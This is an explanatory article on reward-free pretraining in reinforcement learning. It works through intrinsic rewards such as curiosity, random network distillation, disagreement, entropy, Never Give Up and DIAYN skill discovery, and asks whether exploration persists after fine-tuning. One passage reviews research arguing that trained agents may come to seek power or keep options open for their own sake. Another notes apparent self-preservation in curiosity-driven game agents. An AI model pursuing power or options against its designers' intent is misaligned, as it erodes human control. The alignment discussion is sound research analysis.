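# Exploratory and option-seeking behaviour after reward-free pretraining in reinforcement learning

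## Reward-free pretraining and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Usually a person chooses the reward to describe a task, such as points in a game or distance walked by a robot. In reward-free pretraining, the program first spends a long period without a task, learning from a reward it computes from its own experience, for instance for reaching places it has seldom been. The designer then introduces a task and usually removes the self-computed reward. By this point the program has had long practice in exploring, or in moving to positions from which it can reach many others. It is not obvious whether it will keep doing so once it is no longer rewarded for this, or why it would.

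### Agents, returns, actors and critics

Suppose a delivery robot works on an office floor with six rooms along a corridor. The robot's control program is the agent and the building is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state (where the robot stands, which doors are open, whether it carries a parcel) and the agent picks an action, such as rolling forward or pushing a door. The state then changes and the agent receives a reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, which in current systems is a neural network. If the robot has only camera images, a second network, the encoder, first compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

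Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the objective for a policy π as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose delivering a parcel gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With γ at 0.9, a delivery three steps away contributes about 0.73 to the return, and one ten steps away about 0.35. Delay therefore lowers the return even though the reward function includes no penalty for it.

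Many agents divide the work between two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic, written Q, estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark that fixed a common procedure for reward-free pretraining, train the critic to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and a target,

$$\left(Q(s,a)-\left[\,r+\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',\pi(s'))\right]\right)^{2}$$

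where s′ is the next state and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. They train the actor to pick actions that the critic scores highly. Say the critic puts the value of opening the mailroom door at 0.5. The robot opens it, receives no reward, and arrives in a state where the critic scores the actor's next action at 0.8. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training raises the 0.5 towards 0.72, and the actor becomes somewhat more likely to open that door. Reward reaches the actor only by this route, through the critic.

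An agent also has to try actions whose value it does not yet know, or the robot would never find the mailroom. The simplest way to make it explore is to add random noise to its actions. On a large floor with a single parcel, noise alone may take a very long time to produce a first delivery, and until then the agent has no task reward to learn from.

### Rewards without a task

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, defines the task. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, without reference to a task. When designers add it to a task reward, it is called a bonus. One of the simplest intrinsic rewards in the survey by Xie and colleagues is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. If the robot receives 1 for its first entry into the archive, it receives 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Other designs reward the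 agent for observations it predicted badly, for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states, or for acquiring skills that an observer could tell apart by where they lead.

Empowerment is another intrinsic reward. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, so the robot gets a higher reward for standing in the corridor, with six rooms in reach, than for standing in a cupboard. The corresponding behaviour is option-seeking, a preference for states from which the agent can reach many different futures. A novelty reward shrinks as the building becomes familiar, but empowerment still gives the robot a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out.

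Xie and colleagues write of giving agents "intrinsic drives", a phrase with roots in the psychology of infant play. Here the phrase refers to a line in the training code. It is a separate question whether the trained network has anything that deserves the name once that line is removed, and using the same term for both makes them easy to confuse.

### The two phases

The procedure that Laskin and colleagues standardised runs as follows.

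1. The actor, critic and encoder start with random weights, next to an empty replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
2. In pretraining the agent acts, with a little random noise on every action, and stores what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The software draws samples from this store, computes the intrinsic reward for them and updates all three networks. This goes on for up to two million steps.
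3. For each task, a fresh copy of the agent loads the pretrained weights. The replay buffer starts again from empty.
4. In fine-tuning the copy trains for 100,000 steps on the task reward alone.

The benchmark has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a robot arm), with four tasks for each. For example, one pretrained two-legged walker is the starting point for standing, walking, flipping and running.

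Some methods depart from this pattern. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) trains a policy alongside a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond, and uses the world model for planning during fine-tuning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) starts with a model pretrained to produce a family of policies. Given a reward function, the model immediately returns a policy for it, which further training then improves. The question is clearest in the plain version, where fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights but drops the intrinsic reward.

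### Why engineers want it

An agent that learns from one task reward tends to be good only at that task. Laskin and Yarats (2022), in their plain-language article *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, say that training agents like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, on many tasks would likely take billions of steps per task, because nothing learned on one task carries over to the next. Xie and colleagues add that designing a good reward function usually takes expert knowledge, and that an agent trained on a very refined one can hardly cope with a different task. Work on language and vision models suggested an alternative, which is to train a model once on plentiful unlabelled data and then adapt it to many tasks with little further training.

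The hope is that weeks of unsupervised roaming would teach the office robot to operate doors and get down the corridor, whatever job it is given later. Xie and colleagues divide what transfers into two kinds. One is a better representation of the world, which lets the robot interpret a camera image as something like "door, half open". The other is a stock of reusable behaviour. Both can raise the score on the final task, but only the second is directly exploratory or option-seeking. If a robot learns its deliveries quickly after pretraining, the reason may just be that it interprets its camera images better.

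Designers disagree on how much of the behaviour should survive. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains agents on goals that the system sets for itself, with several attempts at each, so that they will explore well when given an unfamiliar task. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses empowerment as the pretraining reward to give later tasks a better initial policy, whereas earlier work had mostly used it to aid exploration during learning or as an end in itself. Liu and Abbeel (2021), however, warn in *Behavior From the Void* that fine-tuning the whole pretrained model can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier learning as a network learns something else. They suggest that when the pretraining and task rewards differ greatly in scale, it might help to reset the parts of the network that produce behaviour.

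### When the intrinsic reward is gone

Switching off the intrinsic reward does not by itself change the robot's behaviour, because the reward is not an input to the actor. At the first step of fine-tuning, the actor has the same weights it had at the end of pretraining, so the robot still heads for the archive. Any change comes from the updates that follow. Going to the archive now yields no reward, so the critic's targets for going there lose a term. The targets do not fall to zero at once, because each also includes the critic's estimate of the next state's value, which it learned from intrinsic reward during pretraining. These old estimates take many updates to fade.

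Partway through this second phase, the robot might carry parcels from the mailroom to the front desk but turn aside on most trips to look into the archive. Some wandering is expected anyway, because noise is still added to its actions. A regular detour like this has at least three possible explanations.

The turn into the archive may be a **leftover tendency** from pretraining that fine-tuning has not undone, either because there have been too few updates or because the task gives little reason to undo it. With γ at 0.99, a ten-step detour reduces the value of a delivery by about 10 percent, and if the critic's errors are larger than that, the actor may get no consistent signal to go straight. Fine-tuning also collects no data in places the robot no longer visits, so the old behaviour may persist there until something brings the robot back, although updates for other rooms can change it,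 since one network handles them all.

If the mail carrier leaves the parcels in a different room every morning, the robot earns its task reward by looking into rooms. A robot without pretraining would eventually learn to do this too. This is **useful exploration**. Pretraining may have given the robot a head start, but the task now rewards the behaviour. Option-seeking can have the same explanation, because the corridor is a sensible place to wait when the robot doesn't know which room it will be needed in next.

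A **lasting drive** would be something stronger, a tendency to pursue novelty or open options after the intrinsic reward is gone, by new means and in new situations, even when this lowers task reward. Suppose the robot is moved to a building it has never been in, with the parcel in plain sight by the entrance. It first fetches a key card, an object that never figured in pretraining, then opens a locked wing, goes round the rooms and delivers the parcel late, and it repeatedly does this sort of thing. A replay of old movements would not include the key card, and the task does not reward visiting the rooms. All of the conditions in the definition matter. Lower task reward alone is weak evidence of a drive, because a robot that learned in one building that searching earns reward may go on searching in another where it doesn't.

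Some people doubt that the last two explanations differ at all. The dispute arose over power, which in this literature means roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. Alexander Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) that training reinforces whatever completes tasks, that many tasks involve gaining power, and that an AI system therefore has a decent chance of coming to seek power for its own sake. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that he could see no difference between this and ordinary prudence. He argued that an agent can sensibly save a little without being able to say what for, and that at some level every agent stops weighing reasons and just acts, as a muscle does when a nerve fires. Turner's answer, as another commenter paraphrased it, was that he meant the agent as a whole seeking power with no wider plan that calls for it. Gwern's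 objection is strong wherever exploring increases reward on average, because both accounts then predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour where exploring keeps losing reward, which an experimenter can arrange for a robot in a simulated building.

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have reason to care about this behaviour because exploring and keeping options open help with almost any goal. Turner (2022) proved in his doctoral thesis that optimal policies tend to seek power, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that training may accidentally reward power-seeking because it so often leads to useful outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the general idea but proves that no suitable notion of power ranks all the options an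 agent might face, which limits how much such theorems predict. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that, for an idealised agent called Self-AIXI, power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. When an ordinary trained system gathers options, an observer can seldom tell which of these explanations applies. Reward-free pretraining rewards the behaviour directly, before any task exists, so if a drive does appear, researchers know where it could have come from, and they can compare the agent with one trained without that reward. Laskin and colleagues caution that agents trained with no task reward may develop policies out of line with human intent.

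## What novelty, entropy and information-gain rewards teach a policy

At the start of pretraining, almost any exploration reward sends the office robot into rooms it has not seen. Later, once the robot has learned the building's layout, some rewards have shrunk to almost nothing while others are as large as ever. Fine-tuning starts from whatever the policy is doing at that point.

### Prediction error

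Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions. Their intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, has an encoder φ and two further networks. The inverse model takes the encodings of two consecutive observations and predicts which action came between them. Training it pushes the encoder to keep whatever the agent can influence and drop the rest, so leaves blowing about outside a window should hardly show up in the encoding. The forward model takes the current encoding and the action and predicts the next encoding. The reward is its squared error,

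$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. Suppose the encoding consists of two numbers, how far a door is open and how far away it is, and η is 1. The robot pushes the archive door for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5), the true encoding is (0.8, 0.3), and the reward is half of 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.20. The same error also trains the forward model. After a few hundred pushes the prediction might be (0.7, 0.3), which brings the reward down to 0.005.

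Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, drop the prediction of the future altogether. Their method, RND for short, starts with a target network f that has random weights and never trains. It turns each observation x into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected, and the reward is the remaining gap,

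$$r(x)=\left\|\hat{f}(x)-f(x)\right\|^2$$

If the target outputs (1, 2) for a view of the archive and the predictor outputs (0.5, 1), the reward is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A training step that moves the predictor's output to (0.6, 1.2) cuts the reward to 0.80. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the gap between the two outputs is a rough measure of novelty, even though the numbers mean nothing in themselves.

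Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) avoids errors from randomness and model limits, because the observation fully determines the target network's output and the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching it.

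### Disagreement as a stand-in for information gain

A reward based on a forward model's prediction error can keep drawing a policy toward random events. If a robot presses a button that lights a red or a green lamp at random, the model keeps making errors however often the robot presses it. A reward for information gain would avoid this because it measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The thousandth press reduces that uncertainty by almost nothing. Calculating information gain exactly would require tracking every plausible model of the environment, so designers approximate it with a handful of models.

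Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five forward models with different starting weights, each on a different random subset of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

$$r_t=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\left\|f(x_t,a_t;\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[f(x_t,a_t;\theta)\right]\right\|^2\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights of one model and the averages run over all five. They took the idea from active learning, in which a program asks for labels on the examples that divide a committee of classifiers most. Say the five models predict that a push will open the door by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees. The mean is 30 and the reward is 200. After more pushes they predict 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31, and the reward is 0.4. For the lamp, with red as 0 and green as 1, all five models end up predicting the average, 0.5. Their disagreement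 is then 0, whereas the squared prediction error remains 0.25 on every press.

The disagreement reward does not depend on the next observation, so the agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. Plan2Explore, an agent that plans inside a world model, also relies on this. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies disagreement to autonomous driving. Several small networks predict the next internal state of a world model, and the driving policy learns to go where their predictions differ.

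### State entropy from distances

Entropy rewards aim at even coverage directly. If p(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, the state entropy is −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is highest when all shares are equal. With camera images the agent can't count visits, because it almost never receives the same image twice. *Behavior From the Void*, which introduced a method called APT (active pre-training), estimates crowding from distances instead. It encodes a batch of states from the replay buffer and gives each one the reward

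$$r(s)=\log\left(c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left\|z-z_j\right\|^{n}\right)$$

where z is the encoded state, the z_j are its k nearest neighbours in the batch, n is the number of dimensions in the encoding and c is 1. Take a one-dimensional encoding and k = 3. A corridor state with neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 earns log 1.2, about 0.18. A state in the rarely visited archive, with neighbours at 4, 5 and 6, earns log 6, about 1.79.

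The result depends on which observations the encoder places far apart. APT trains the encoder to give similar codes to two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of one image and dissimilar codes to different images. Unlike ICM's training, this does not single out what the agent can control. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021) presents a related method, Proto-RL. Like APT, it gives a larger reward for states that are farther from their near neighbours. As it explores, it also learns prototypes, which are reference points that each represent a cluster of similar observations.

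### Which rewards fade

In a building where nothing happens at random, the ICM, RND and disagreement rewards all fall towards zero as their networks learn. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls this a serious drawback of RND. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states.

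A policy can lose exploratory skill before any task reward is introduced if it keeps training on an intrinsic reward that has fallen close to zero. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it on the third level without further training, where it covered a mean distance of 319. After another 1.5 million iterations of curiosity-only training on the third level, the distance fell to 97.5. Their explanation is that the agent could not get past a hard spot, everything before that spot was already familiar, and updates with almost no reward gradually degraded the policy. Some of the earlier learning survived, since an agent trained from scratch on that level reached only 11.8 after the same number of iterations. On the second level, where the night-time colours had impaired the pretrained policy, the same further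 training raised the distance from 32 to 466.

APT's reward does not fade in this way, because it depends on distances to neighbours in a batch of states, not in everything the agent has visited. Those distances need not shrink as the buffer grows. If the robot covers the building evenly, every state earns roughly the same positive reward. If it then neglects the archive for long enough, archive states become sparse in the batch and their reward rises again.

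Most systems rescale the intrinsic reward, which complicates this division. APT divides it by a running mean, and RND by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns. *InDRiVE* subtracts a moving average and divides by a moving standard deviation. Once those averages have adjusted, a difference in disagreement of 0.4 between two states late in training can affect the policy as much as a difference of 200 did early on. A reward that shrinks toward zero in the formula can therefore keep shaping the policy at nearly full strength, possibly through small leftover errors that are no longer a good measure of novelty.

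### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed a reward that would keep an agent exploring throughout training. It multiplies a short-term measure of novelty by a long-term one:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{episodic}}\cdot\min\left\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},L\right\},\qquad r_t^{\text{episodic}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}K(f(x_t),f_i)}+c}$$

The episodic part uses a memory that starts empty in every episode. At each step the agent encodes its observation with f, a network that, like ICM's encoder, learns to predict actions. It compares the code with its nearest neighbours f_i in the memory and then stores it. The similarity K is 1 for an identical code and about 0.001 for a code at a typical distance, and c is 0.001. The sum therefore approximates how many times the agent has visited this state in the current episode.

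The long-term factor α equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error for this observation exceeds the running average. The formula limits α to between 1 and L, with L set to 5.

Suppose the robot enters the archive for the first time today, and the ten nearest codes in its memory are all at the typical distance. The sum is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the episodic reward is about 9.9. Early in training, the RND error for the archive might be two standard deviations above average, so α is 3 and the full reward is about 30. If the robot keeps returning until its memory holds four identical codes, the episodic reward falls to 0.5. The next morning the memory is empty, and once it has filled with codes from other rooms, a visit to the archive again earns an episodic reward of about 9.9. Months later the RND error for the archive is below average, but the formula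 keeps α from falling below 1, so the full reward for such a visit equals the episodic reward of about 9.9.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the agent in a maze of 21 by 21 cells, newly generated for every episode, with walls that changed colour at random at every step. There was no task reward, and walking into a wall ended the episode. The agent learned something like depth-first search: it followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often by a few dozen steps, to reach an unexplored one. Agents trained with RND, or with an untrained encoder in place of f, also learned to avoid the walls. But they did not search the maze, because the changing colours made even moving back and forth between two cells look new.

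The maze result is unusual because the agent had never been in these mazes, so it could not have memorised a route. It had learned a procedure for searching new mazes. Two features of the design probably matter. The network has a recurrent memory, so it can act differently at a junction depending on where it has already been. Unlike the plain agents described earlier, it also receives the previous intrinsic reward as an input, so its behaviour might change as soon as fine-tuning begins if the designer sets that input to zero.

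Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of a reward that never fades. They write that the value function encodes the exploratory behaviour, so "it cannot be easily turned off". To address this, they trained a separate policy within the same network on task reward alone.

### Why the last policy need not explore

The policies produced during a training run can together cover a whole building even if no single policy does. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, traced this to the way exploration rewards change during training. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from the states it has visited so far, improves its policy for that reward, visits new states, and recomputes the reward. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a solution that picks one fixed action in each state, so nothing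 in the procedure requires any single policy to spread its visits.

Suppose the robot can visit only one of two rooms per episode, and its reward for entering a room is −log₂ of that room's share of past visits. After nine episodes in the archive and one in the mailroom, entering the archive earns 0.15 and entering the mailroom earns 3.32, so the best policy is to go to the mailroom every time. After enough of those visits, the archive has the smaller share and the best policy switches to going there every time.

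Each of these two policies visits only one room, so its state entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a coin toss at the start of each episode decides between them, each room gets half the visits and the entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The replay buffer from the whole run resembles this mixture, but the actor that the designer saves at the end of training is only one of the two policies, so its entropy is 0 bits.

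Lee and colleagues observed this kind of alternation in a small grid world, where the policy shifted its visits between the left and right halves. To address it, they keep the policies from the whole run and draw one at random for each episode, a method they call the historical average policy. They also fit the estimate of past visits to the whole run instead of to the latest policy. In a test where a simulated robot arm had to find an unknown goal, their method without averaging did about as well as ICM, the best competitor. Averaging improved the results, and so did training several policies side by side, though the gains overlapped.

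The argument has limits because training may not find the fixed-action solution, even though one exists, and many agents learn with some built-in randomness in their actions. A fixed route can also cover a lot if the episode is long enough to visit all six rooms. But unless it acts at random, a policy without memory cannot leave the same spot in the corridor for the archive at nine o'clock and for the mailroom at ten. The recurrent network in *Never Give Up* can, which helps explain why its final policy searches.

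The difference between what a whole training run explores and what its final policy explores matters for fine-tuning. The standard procedure of Laskin and colleagues loads the last actor and empties the replay buffer, which discards the data that was certain to be diverse. The difference also matters when reading reports of coverage. Without any task reward, one RND run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are far apart. But Burda and colleagues counted rooms over the entire training run, and they note that the agent had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it became routine. The 2017 maps from Pathak and colleagues are better evidence about a single policy because they show a trained agent visiting many rooms of a 3D maze within one 2,100-step episode. The agent often crossed the whole map.

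### What curiosity-only agents did

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations and two 3D mazes. Agents using features from an inverse model, as in ICM, scored more game points than a random agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those using features from a fixed random network did so in 70 percent. An ant-like simulated robot began to walk. The Mario agent reached 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. When curiosity-trained agents controlled both sides of a Pong game, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

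Game points are a weak measure of exploration. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and also produces increasingly complicated patterns of bricks, which are harder to predict. The researchers suspect that game designers tend to make new sights and points coincide. Where they don't coincide, the agents could do worse than random play, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

The agents also avoided dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. They removed it because it can reveal the task, since in some games a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death was just a transition to the opening screen, which the agents had seen many times and could predict well, so reaching it brought little reward. This apparent self-preservation depended on where the game restarted, and the same reward would have favoured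 dying if it had led to an unfamiliar level.

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents that also received task reward first collected the rewards they could obtain reliably, then jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. An observer could easily mistake this behaviour for a taste for danger. The agents were still receiving the exploration bonus, so this behaviour doesn't show what would persist without it.

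The large-scale study tested the effect of noise by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents received a curiosity reward plus a reward for reaching a goal. The television slowed learning drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in ordinary games, but it appeared in the later RND paper, where Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for forward prediction error oscillated between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It scored 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND.

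The more recent *InDRiVE* compares disagreement, ICM and RND rewards, though only in driving. It uses the same agent, features, replay data and training budget for each, so differences between the resulting policies are easier to attribute to the reward.

### What fine-tuning inherits

If a prediction-error or disagreement reward fades and isn't rescaled, the critic's targets are close to zero by the end of pretraining, so it has little intrinsic value left to unlearn. The actor may still have general skills that most tasks reinforce, such as following corridors or jumping over obstacles. Pathak and colleagues found that an agent pretrained on curiosity in one 3D maze learned to reach a distant goal in another faster than an agent trained from scratch on curiosity and the task reward together. The transfer of skills, or of a better encoder, explains this result at least as well as a persistent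 tendency to explore.

If pretraining stops earlier, the archive may still be novel. The critic then assigns it a high value, and the actor goes there often. This is the clearest source of the leftover detours described earlier. If the reward is forward prediction error, a source of noise can have the same effect whenever pretraining stops, because its value in the critic never declined.

The problem with APT is the scale of its reward, which averages about 1 after division by the running mean. With γ at 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 100, so a critic that has learned this assigns a value near 100 to every well-covered part of the building. If a parcel delivery is worth 1, an error of 2 percent in the old estimates is larger than the delivery reward. Unevenness in the old estimates changes which action looks best, and the actor will follow it until the critic has adjusted,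 whereas a surplus that is equal everywhere does not affect the choice.

*Never Give Up* can teach a policy a search procedure that works in places the agent has never visited. Of the behaviours these rewards produce, this comes closest to what a lasting drive to explore would require, but the maze experiment kept the intrinsic reward on and had no task reward that searching could reduce. Searching helps when goals are hidden, so fine-tuning on such a task may preserve the procedure. If the goal is always visible, each detour delays the reward, and the updates should gradually remove the search procedure.

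## What skill-discovery and empowerment rewards teach a policy

Skill-discovery rewards depend on whether an observer could tell from the state which of several behaviours the agent is carrying out, whereas the rewards described so far depend on which states the agent visits. They train one network to behave in many ways, and an extra input, the skill variable, selects among them. A skill is the behaviour that goes with one fixed value of this variable. In the office, the software might give the robot a number from 1 to 4 each morning, and over time the robot would learn a different way of spending the day for each number.

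Unlike the reward, the skill variable is an input to the actor, so if the designer stops varying it when moving on to a task, the behaviour changes immediately.

### Mutual information between skill and state

Write Z for the skill and S for the state that the observer sees. (In APT's formula z was an encoded state. From here on it is one particular skill.) The mutual information between them measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and there are two equivalent ways to write it:

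$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$$

H(Z) is the observer's uncertainty about the skill before it sees anything, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after it sees the state. H(S) is the entropy of the states visited by all the skills together, and H(S|Z) is the average entropy of the states visited by a single skill.

Suppose a robot has four equally likely skills, and each keeps it in a different room. H(Z) is 2 bits, and the room identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. The other form also gives 2 bits. Across all four skills, the robot visits the four rooms equally often, so H(S) is 2 bits, and each skill uses only one room, so H(S|Z) is 0.

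If every skill instead sends the robot round all four rooms, H(S) is still 2 bits, but H(S|Z) is also 2 bits, so the mutual information is 0, the lowest possible score. The robot gets this score even though it explores far more on any given day than the previous one did.

Covering more ground doesn't necessarily increase mutual information either. If each skill alternates between its own room and its own stretch of corridor, the robot visits eight places. H(S) rises to 3 bits and H(S|Z) rises to 1 bit, so the difference remains 2 bits. With four skills, mutual information cannot exceed 2 bits, and it reaches that limit once the observer can always tell the skills apart.

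### DIAYN's reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, built a reward on H(Z) − H(Z|S). Their method, DIAYN, draws a skill at random at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. All skills are equally likely, which holds H(Z) at its maximum. A second network, the discriminator q, looks at the state and estimates the probability of each skill. The reward is

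$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the robot is running skill 2 and the discriminator gives skill 2 a probability of 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28 nats. A probability of 0.25 is no better than guessing and earns 0. A probability of 0.01, which the robot might get for straying into a room that skill 3 normally occupies, earns about −3.22. The most a skill can earn per step is log 4, about 1.39.

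The discriminator trains alongside the policy, and both do better when the skills are easy to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast this with methods that set two networks against each other, which are often unstable. They also keep the probability of drawing each skill fixed, to avoid a problem with an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control. That method learned the probabilities and drew the more varied skills more often, so the others had no chance to improve. On a simulated running robot, it soon drew only a handful of skills.

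DIAYN's full objective also includes the entropy of the actions within each skill, which favours skills that act as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states other skills visit. For small grids, Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that the only optimum divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill visits its own states equally often.

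In simulation, the method produced recognisable behaviours without any task reward. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. An ant-like robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though none of its skills walked in a straight line. Different skills can pass through the same states. In a test where the agent started in a hallway, all the skills left through it and separated in the large room beyond, because an agent that maximises its return will accept several unrewarded steps to reach rewarded ones.

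### What one skill does on its own

These methods spread variety across the skills, so a policy held to one value of the skill variable may repeat one behaviour, as the falling cheetah does. Even at DIAYN's theoretical optimum with four skills, a robot held to skill 2 would patrol only a quarter of the building.

Such a skill doesn't have to keep options open either. Suppose the building has a storage cell with a one-way door, so that a robot that goes in can't get out. An option-seeking agent would avoid this cell above all others, but DIAYN can train a skill to stay there. If skill 4 always goes in and the other skills never do, the discriminator soon identifies skill 4 with near certainty, and the robot earns close to 1.39 nats on every step it spends inside. The action-entropy term adds to the incentive to stay, because the robot can move at random in the cell without entering another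 skill's territory.

Some of the apparent exploration during pretraining therefore comes from the code that draws the skill. In the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, the DIAYN agent has a 16-dimensional skill variable and receives a new value every 50 steps. Its behaviour changes often because the network is responding to this changing input. Drawing skills at random gives the final agent the kind of variety that Lee and colleagues got by keeping old policies, but it requires only one saved network, provided someone keeps drawing skills.

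Fine-tuning usually stops drawing new skills and trains a single one. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the skill that already earned the most task reward and trained it further on that reward. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed the benchmark's convention for their main results and chose the skill at random. Another option is to freeze the skills and train a controller to choose among them, which preserves their variety.

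The pretrained critic may discourage exploration. With γ at 0.99, a skill that earns 1.28 on every step has a return of about 128, and every step in another skill's territory lowers it. The critic will have learned to score familiar territory highly and the way out of it lower. This gives the robot an advantage if the parcel is in that territory. Otherwise, fine-tuning has to overcome the robot's tendency to stay there before it will search elsewhere. Eysenbach and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they chose the best skill for each task. They found that loading the pretrained critic sped up learning further, and noted that the skill reward happened to be close to the task reward for the best skill. On the half cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper, agents that started from a skill learned faster than agents with random weights, not counting the pretraining steps.

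### Changing the objective for wider coverage

Xiao and colleagues tested several methods in a two-dimensional maze. Each method learned ten skills over 250,000 steps from the same starting point. The skills learned by DIAYN and by DADS, a method based on H(S) − H(S|Z), followed clearly separate paths but never reached the upper right of the maze.

DIAYN's reward suggests why. The discriminator has no training data from parts of the maze that no skill has visited. If its estimate there is close to chance, the reward is about 0, so a skill that already earns 1.28 per step elsewhere loses reward by going there. The action-entropy term counteracts this, but Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1. The version that Laskin and colleagues benchmarked omits the term, because every agent in their benchmark trains a deterministic actor on the intrinsic reward alone.

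That DADS failed too is less surprising than it may seem. The two forms of mutual information are equal, so switching from one to the other cannot move the optimum. It only changes which quantities the software has to estimate. APS, short for active pretraining with successor features, takes advantage of this. As Laskin and colleagues describe it, APS estimates H(S) from the distances between neighbouring states, as APT does, and adds a term for H(S|Z):

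$$r^{\text{APS}}(s)=r^{\text{APT}}(s)+\log q(s\mid z)$$

Here q(s|z) is an estimate of how likely the skill is to visit the state. APS computes it from successor features, which summarise what a policy will encounter later. In the earlier APT example, the reward was log 1.2 for a crowded corridor state and log 6 for a sparse archive state. The difference is log 5, so ignoring any rescaling, APS gives the archive state a higher reward unless q(s|z) is more than five times as high for the corridor state. DIAYN's reward would be the same for both states if the discriminator were equally sure of the skill in each.

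The main text of the benchmark paper appears to swap DIAYN and APS. It assigns H(S) − H(S|Z) to DIAYN and H(Z) − H(Z|S) to APS, but the paper's appendix and reward formulas do the reverse. The formulas show that the appendix is correct, because DIAYN's contains the probability of a skill given a state, which belongs to H(Z|S), and APS's contains the probability of a state given a skill, which belongs to H(S|Z).

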